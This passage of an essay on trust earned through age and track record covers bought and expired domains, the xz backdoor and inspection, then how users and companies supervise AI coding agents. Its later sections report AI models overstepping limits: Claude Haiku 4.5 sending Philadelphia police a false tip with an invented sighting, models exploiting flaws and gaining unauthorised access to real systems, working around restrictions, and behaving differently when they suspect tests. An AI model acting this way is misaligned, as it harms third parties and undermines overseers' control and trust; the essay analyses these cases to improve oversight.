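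A seller can age thousands of accounts at once with hardly any extra work, so age may add little to the price. This price replaces hT, the cost of holding an identity, in the cost condition. If two-year-old accounts sell for $5, a rule that requires two years deters only attacks that earn less than $5 per account.

Some buyers acquire an established domain as well as an account. Many websites loaded JavaScript directly from polyfill.io to help old browsers display modern pages. In February 2024 a company called Funnull bought the domain and the project's GitHub account. In June the security company Sansec reported that the script was sending some visitors to scam sites, and that more than 100,000 websites used it. Those websites had trusted the domain for years, but its new owner had no comparable track record.

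### Inheriting age

People and programs can also keep trusting a name after its owner gives it up. Old links still lead to an expired domain, and old programs may still contact it for updates. Whoever registers the domain next receives that traffic, just as a buyer can choose the pictures in an old dataset that links to the domain.

Lever and colleagues (2016), in *Domain-Z: 28 Registrations Later*, call this residual trust and measured its abuse over six years. They found 27,758 domains on public blocklists that had expired before someone re-registered them for malicious use, and another 238,279 among the domains that malware contacted. These are counts of abuse, so they don't show what share of re-registered domains are dangerous.

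An expired domain can also give an attacker control of an old software package. By May 2022, nobody had updated ctx, a small Python package, since 2014, and the domain of its maintainer's email address had expired. That month somebody registered the domain, used it to receive a password-reset message for the maintainer's PyPI account, and published versions of ctx that stole users' credentials. The attacker gained control of a package more than seven years old for the price of a domain. Tanaka and colleagues note that researchers treat expired maintainer domains as a warning sign on npm too.

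### Resetting the clock

The most direct remedy for bought or inherited age is to restart the clock when the owner changes. PyPI now checks for expired domains in its users' email addresses and no longer treats those addresses as verified. The check affected more than 1,800 addresses in its first months, and it would probably have stopped the attack on ctx. The sale of polyfill.io was public four months before Sansec's report, and the project's original creator had urged websites to remove the script. A website that reset its trust at the sale would have had plenty of time to remove it.

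Many changes of owner leave no public trace. Someone who sells an account can hand over the password, for example. Lever and colleagues developed a method that finds some of these hidden changes by looking for signs of new ownership in DNS records. But a rule that reset a domain's age at every such sign could also reset it when a company merges, moves to new servers or changes email providers.

A system can start counting age from zero again after a sudden change in behaviour, even if the owner seems to be the same. Palo Alto Networks' detector works on this principle. But about 96% of the domains it found were not classed as malicious, and an ordinary shop's site may get a burst of traffic because a newspaper mentions it. A burst is therefore a better reason to inspect a domain than to block it. An attacker could avoid detection by increasing traffic gradually, but this would slow the attack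 and give other people longer to notice it.

Neither kind of reset would have exposed Tan, who owned the same account throughout and kept doing similar work. But Tan's permissions did change. A project could start a new trial period whenever it lets a contributor publish releases, however long they have been contributing, and have someone else review each release during that period.

### Counting work instead of days

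A defender can give credit for useful activity but not for time alone. This defeats anyone who registers a domain or an account and leaves it idle. It also raises k, the cost of good behaviour, which lets trust grow faster. But it is hard to choose activity that an attacker can't easily fake. An attacker can make ten trivial edits in minutes, and fake accounts can praise one another.

In the xz attack, this remedy would have helped most against Tan's apparent supporters, Kumar and Ens. Tan had done real work, but they had no history on the mailing list. If Collin had given their complaints little weight for that reason, he would have felt less pressure to hand over control. But ignoring newcomers also means ignoring honest users, whose first message is often a complaint about something that doesn't work.

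### Limiting what trust can buy

Limiting how much an account can put at risk in proportion to its track record reduces the loss when a patient attacker finally acts. Banks do this with credit limits, but one attacker can use many identities and many lenders. If 7,000 invented people each borrow $29,000, no single loan looks unusual. The limit has to apply to the attacker's total borrowing as far as possible, so lenders need to look for identities that share an address, a phone number or a spending pattern.

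Some stakes are hard to divide. A new version of xz can reach a very large number of servers, and a maintainer can't publish a hundredth of a release. A phased rollout would help if a backdoor did something noticeable on the first computers to receive it. The xz backdoor was designed to wait for a command from the attacker, so a small first group might have noticed only slow logins.

### Inspection after acceptance

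Many tests of age end when the applicant passes, and a patient attacker plans to act after that. Random inspections remove this safe period. They work best against frauds that need many separate steps. If an inspector checks 10% of invoices at random and recognises every false one, a fraudster who needs to submit 20 has only a 12% chance of getting them all through. At the same inspection rate, an attacker who needs only one malicious software release has a 90% chance. It makes sense to sample routine actions and to check every action that could do great damage on its own.

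Galiani and Mettola La Giglia (2026), in *Le Bureau des Légendes*, offer some theoretical support for continued monitoring. They model a double agent whom two rival intelligence agencies coerce into service. The agencies keep learning from the agent's behaviour and the risk of exposure accumulates, so the arrangement always collapses eventually. How long it lasts depends partly on the quality of monitoring. But the agent may do the damage before being exposed, and Benabou and Laroque's result suggests that some deceivers can pass off their deceptions as honest errors for a very long time.

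The person being inspected also shouldn't be able to influence the inspection. Tan's request to OSS-Fuzz attracted little attention because Tan was a trusted maintainer and the request concerned a technical setting. A request to weaken a test should get more scrutiny than an ordinary change, whoever makes it. Inspection is also less informative if its target can recognise it, as with AI models that behave differently when tested.

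### Whether age tests still pay

Age tests remain useful because many attackers are impatient or have little to gain. Nosyk and colleagues found that cheaper registrations attract more phishing, which suggests that even small costs matter to people who need thousands of domains. Requiring each domain to be a month old has a similar effect, since the attacker has to pay in advance and some domains may be discovered or become useless before the attacker earns anything from them.

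However, counting attackers can exaggerate the benefit of an age test, because those most willing to wait are likely to be those with the most to gain. Suppose 80 of 100 attackers are impatient and would each cause $1,000 of damage, while the other 20 are patient and would each cause $50,000. A test that stops all the impatient ones removes 80% of the attackers but only about 7% of the damage.

Requiring a month-old account is reasonable for posting links on a forum, where most abuse takes little effort and moderators can delete it. But when someone publishes software to a million computers, a second person should examine each release, even if the publisher's account is ten years old.

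## Supervising AI agents by their record

People also relax their checks on AI agents after a period without trouble. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for permission before each action by default, but users could switch to automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

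Experienced users still paid some attention. They interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work Claude does between two messages from the user), compared with about 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Many experienced users had probably stopped approving each step in advance and stepped in only when something looked wrong.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* treats the gradual rise in automatic approval as a sign of accumulating trust, but adds that some people may just have been adjusting the settings to their taste as they learned the product. Comparing users by number of sessions may also exaggerate how much any one person changes, because people who give up on Claude early after bad experiences never reach 750 sessions.

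The longest turns nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concluded that users were giving the models less freedom than they could handle. But a model that can finish a long task may still do damage in the process.

### What a user's approval is worth

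Users' trust in an agent would track its reliability if they relaxed because they had checked its work and found it good. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that many of them check very little. Users rejected 39% of Claude's plans but approved 97% of its requests for permission to take a single action, which they seem to click through out of habit.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

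If a reviewer approves every safe command and 95% of dangerous ones, an approval is almost no evidence that a command is safe, because it multiplies the odds by only 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Anthropic's automatic check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, so its approval could multiply the odds by up to nine.

The testers had no project of their own to protect, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that auto mode beats manual approval. But it found a similar gap in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged: 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People may choose manual approval for riskier work, which could explain part of that gap.

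A developer who has approved 1,000 commands may have read only the first few dozen carefully. The record is still evidence about faults the developer would have noticed without reading the commands, such as a deleted file or a program that no longer starts, but it is weak evidence about faults like a password copied into the wrong place.

An agent's record under supervision reflects its supervisor's work as well as its own. If a user interrupts 9% of turns and some of those interruptions prevent an accident, the record would have been worse without them. Someone who then turns on automatic approval and stops watching is relying on the agent to work unsupervised, which it has no record of doing.

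### How long agents' code lasts

Public code projects keep a history of every change, which makes it possible to check an agent's work months later. An agent usually submits its code as a pull request, a proposed change that a project can review and then merge. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects. It followed each line until somebody changed or deleted it, or until the end of 2025. About half of the pull requests came from agents and the rest from people.

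They tested whether agents write disposable code, which projects merge quickly and soon have to rewrite, and found no sign of it. When every pull request counted equally, a line of agent code was about 17% less likely to be changed at any given moment than a line of human code in the same project. The difference came from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mainly GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. Code from Devin, which works more independently, lasted about as long as human code.

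Among the lines that changed, the median time to the first change was 40 days. Within two weeks of merging, 9.6% of human-written lines and 12.0% of Devin's had changed. By the end of the study, those figures had risen to 34.5% and 38.0%. A two-week check would have missed at least two-thirds of the changes.

However, a line's survival is weak evidence that it is correct. Projects change good code when they add features, and Rahman and colleagues classed only about a third of the later changes as bug fixes, for agents and humans alike. Bad code can also survive because nobody runs it, just as a false date can survive in a Wikipedia paragraph that no editor has checked.

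Studies that count repairs are less favourable to agents. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), by the same three researchers, describes a study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues that looked for a confirmed fix to the same file within 30 days. The odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for human ones. Xia and Miller found that agents' lines lasted about as long as human lines but received more corrective changes. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the result for corrective changes depended on how they identified corrections.

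It's therefore plausible that agents' code lasts as long as human code and still needs more repairs. All the code studied had also been accepted into a project, often after a person had reviewed it. The pull requests date from before August 2025, so the agents behind them were more than a year old when the second study appeared.

### Faults that surface late

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was running an automated test in which it had to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page, run by the Philadelphia police, asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

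The model's instructions barred it from logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. But they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's account in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the false tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October. That was 81 days after the model sent it. The police put the delay at two months and called it unacceptable.

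The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, which prevented any harm to the investigation but also meant that no detective read the tip and complained. For 81 days, anyone at the police department who judged the model by complaints would have found nothing wrong with it. The run's label was still pending, like that of a fraudulent payment the victim hasn't noticed.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and other cases, including one in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. It rates their real-world impact as minimal and counts only the cases identified so far. Anthropic had already reviewed more than 141,000 items from its earlier cybersecurity testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). On 30 July, the company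 disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems.

A supervisor who keeps full logs can do the same and correct the record afterwards. Until then, it makes sense to give recent weeks less weight than older ones, because recent faults have had less time to surface.

### Records of models that are gone

By the time late faults surface, the user may have switched to another model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report for METR, finds that these horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the leading model has a horizon about three times as long as the model that led six months earlier.

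The pace at which time horizons grow is better established than the horizon of any particular model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

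Individual versions can follow each other even faster. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The estimated horizon was about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, compared with about five for Opus 4.5, although the plausible range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Outside measurements can't always keep up. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may not measure a new model for some time and may skip some releases entirely.

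A better model will probably make fewer mistakes on the old tasks, so its predecessor's record still has some value. But some of that record may be clean only because the old model wasn't capable of certain faults. Most of the behaviour described in Anthropic's October report was what the company calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. A model that can't find a way around the restriction has to stop, but its successor may find one immediately.

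As with self-driving cars, a new version of an agent can need more fresh evidence than the old one did, even if it is probably no worse. A user can collect some of this evidence by running the new version on old tasks in a copy of the workspace, which takes computing time but hardly any calendar time. This works for tasks whose correct result is known, and it covers only the situations that the old tasks contained.

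### New tasks and higher stakes

Haiku 4.5 had been on the market for about nine months when it sent the false tip, so its age was no protection. Few of its users had probably asked it to invent tasks for itself on random websites. Even a long record of answering questions and editing code would contain little evidence of what it would do with a police form.

Users often allow an agent to do much more than they have seen it do. Claude Code lets users write rules that allow certain commands to run without approval. A user who has approved a dozen harmless Python scripts may add a rule that allows anything written in Python, including a script that deletes a database. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules for shell commands, and that most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. Claude Code's auto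 mode does not apply such broad rules.

A count of clean tasks also doesn't measure how much damage each task could have done. Anthropic graded the flagged sessions on a scale from 0 to 10, where overwriting a scratch file that the user can restore scores 0, deleting rows from a company's live database scores 7, and leaking all of a company's source code scores 10. An agent with 3,000 clean tasks near the bottom of this scale might never have had access to a live database. Its record supports giving it more low-risk tasks, but not access to a live database.

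A separate count for each kind of task and level of potential damage would be more useful. An agent might then have 3,000 clean edits, 40 clean database changes and no payments. Deciding how finely to divide the tasks is difficult, because with enough categories every task is the first of its kind.

### Records from tests

Developers can fill some of these gaps with tests, which can present rare and dangerous situations without risking real damage. A test is evidence about ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both, and models often suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

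Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation of why it withheld the full results of one set of tests that put Haiku 4.5 in extreme situations. The model had often written that it thought the scenarios were tests, and Anthropic expected that it also suspected this when it didn't mention it. Anthropic therefore didn't trust the results to show how the model would behave if such a situation were real.

Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests but identifies 900 of them as probable tests. If it would behave well in those 900 however it behaves elsewhere, passing them has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of how it behaves otherwise. Only the other 100 passes are evidence, and in practice nobody can be sure which ones they are. By the rule of three, 100 passes without a failure support a failure rate below 3%, whereas 1,000 would support one below 0.3%.

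Suspicion doesn't prove that a model would behave worse in real use, and a failed test is still a good reason to investigate. But these doubts make clean records from real work more valuable, provided the work is low-stakes and somebody checks it.

### Holding what nobody can undo

An agent does nothing while it waits for approval. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, though those teams may already have been more productive. The easiest way to reduce the waiting is to let the agent take reversible actions without approval and hold the rest for review.

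In broad terms, auto mode uses a classifier to check each action and block those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed at something outside the user's workspace. Claude then looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, where a stranger could have read it before anyone deleted it. The classifier blocked this, and the user decided what to do next.

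Whether an action is reversible depends on the circumstances. A common command that resets a project to its last saved state is harmless if the user has just saved everything, but can destroy a day's work otherwise. Auto mode therefore checks the project's state before deciding. It also checks whether code is going to a private or a public location, because the same command sends it to either.

A reversible action can also become permanent with time. If a company keeps backups for 30 days, it can undo a deletion that somebody notices within that time. A deletion that goes unnoticed for 81 days, as the false tip did, is permanent. A company should therefore keep its backups for longer than its faults usually go unnoticed, or treat deletions as irreversible from the start.

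The classifier can also miss a dangerous action, as it did for 11% of the commands in Anthropic's experiment. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves. When irreversible actions can be defined in advance, such as all payments and all messages to customers, a fixed rule is safer than judging each one. A rule against submitting forms to outside websites would have stopped the Philadelphia tip.

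### An example with 400 tasks a day

Suppose a company's agent completes 400 tasks a day. Of these, 380 are reversible, such as drafting documents, and 20 are irreversible, such as sending payments. A reviewer needs five minutes per task. Reviewing everything takes 33 hours a day, more than four people's work, while reviewing only the irreversible tasks takes an hour and 40 minutes.

The company wants to be 95% confident that the agent makes serious errors on fewer than one reversible task in 1,000. By the rule of three, that takes 3,000 reversible tasks with no serious errors. The company also expects a new version of the model after 76 days, based on the two and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It always reviews the 20 irreversible tasks before they go ahead, but it lets the reversible ones run immediately and reviews some or all of them afterwards.

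| Reversible tasks reviewed per day | Total reviewer hours per day | Days to reach 3,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 380 (all) | 33.3 | 8 |
| 76 (20%) | 8.0 | 40 |
| 19 (5%) | 3.3 | 158 |
| 0 | 1.7 | Never |

If the company reviews 5% of tasks, the model will be out of use before the company has half the evidence it needs. At 20%, the company will have enough evidence only after more than half of the model's time in use has passed. It's better to review heavily at first and then cut back. Reviewing everything for eight days and 5% after that takes about 490 hours over the 76 days, compared with about 610 for a steady 20%, and the company has its evidence a month sooner. If the reviewers find one serious error, the company will need to review about 4,700 tasks instead of 3,000, and more if it changes the agent to correct the fault.

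The company can't get this far with the irreversible tasks. In 76 days the agent completes 1,520 of them, which supports a rate below about one in 500, but only on the day before the model is replaced. The company should keep reviewing these tasks, since the reviews take less than two hours a day and no record it could collect in time would justify stopping.

All of this assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, 3,000 clean reviews would be equivalent to about 408 perfect ones, and the company could claim only that the rate of serious errors was below about one in 136. Reviewers are also most likely to tire and approve everything during the eight days of heavy reviewing. The company can measure what share of errors they catch by slipping a few harmless fake ones into the queue, much as Anthropic did.

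### Many copies at once

A developer with many customers can collect thousands of tasks in an hour. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. One person doing five sessions a day would need about 220 years to match that. But those seven months included both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so the sessions are not a record of one model.

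Running more copies of an agent makes completed tasks accumulate faster, but it doesn't make faults surface sooner. Suppose 3,000 copies each complete one task on Monday, and nobody reviews the results. Serious errors surface on their own at a constant rate, after 30 days on average. Only about 3% of any errors would have surfaced by Tuesday, so a day without complaints provides about as much evidence as 98 fully checked tasks with no errors. That is enough to support an error rate below about one in 33. If there are still no complaints, the figure is about one in 630 after 30 days and one in 950 after 90 days. If reviewers could find the same errors by reading the results, the company could support its figure of one in 1,000 as soon as they had checked all 3,000 tasks and found none, possibly by Monday evening.

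The copies' faults also have to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 tasks are made up of 150 kinds, with 20 examples of each, and every copy gets a given kind either always right or always wrong. The 3,000 tasks then count as only 150 trials, which is enough to support a claim that the agent fails on fewer than one kind in 50.

Copies of one model are likely to share faults like this because they share habits. For example, a thousand coding agents that always install the newest release could all have installed the malicious version of axios in the same three hours, even if each had a clean record until that morning.

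Rahman and colleagues compared Devin's code with human code across projects in 22 ways. When they treated every line as independent, they found that Devin's code was changed sooner in 15 of the 22 comparisons. When they allowed for the fact that one commit often changes many lines in the same project, they found this in only three, no more than after shuffling the labels at random. A supervisor who wants an accurate count might therefore count projects or kinds of task, and spread the copies over as many of them as possible.

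### Widening permissions in stages

A company can trust an agent gradually, raising the amount at stake in each task as the agent's record grows. Suppose the company accepts an expected loss of $1 per task. After 300 clean tasks the error rate is probably below 1%, so the agent may take on tasks where an error would cost up to $100. After 3,000 the limit rises to $1,000, and after 30,000 to $10,000.

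If the company in the example reviewed all 380 reversible tasks, it would reach the first of these limits within a day, the second within eight days, and the third in 79 days, which is three days longer than the model lasts. These calculations also assume that errors are no more common on expensive tasks than on cheap ones, and that the agent isn't waiting until the stakes are high enough to misbehave. For large amounts, a second check on each task is more practical than a longer record.

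Permissions should also be able to shrink, and much faster than they grow. Auto mode goes back to asking the user for approval after it has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in one session, no matter how many clean sessions came before.

Developers can stage a release in a similar way. Anthropic used auto mode internally and had outsiders attack it before making it the default for individual and small-team plans in August 2026. It kept the mode opt-in for large companies for the time being so that their administrators could review the change. Earlier groups provide evidence for later ones only if somebody studies their results before the next group starts.

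A customer can do the same with each new model. The company could give the new version 10% of the reversible tasks, or 38 a day, and leave the rest to the old one. Reviewing all 38 takes just over three hours a day, and after eight days the new version has completed its first 300 tasks. During that time, a fault shared by every copy of the new version would affect at most 38 tasks a day instead of 380. However, the company has to keep using the older, weaker model for another week, and the developer has to keep that model available.
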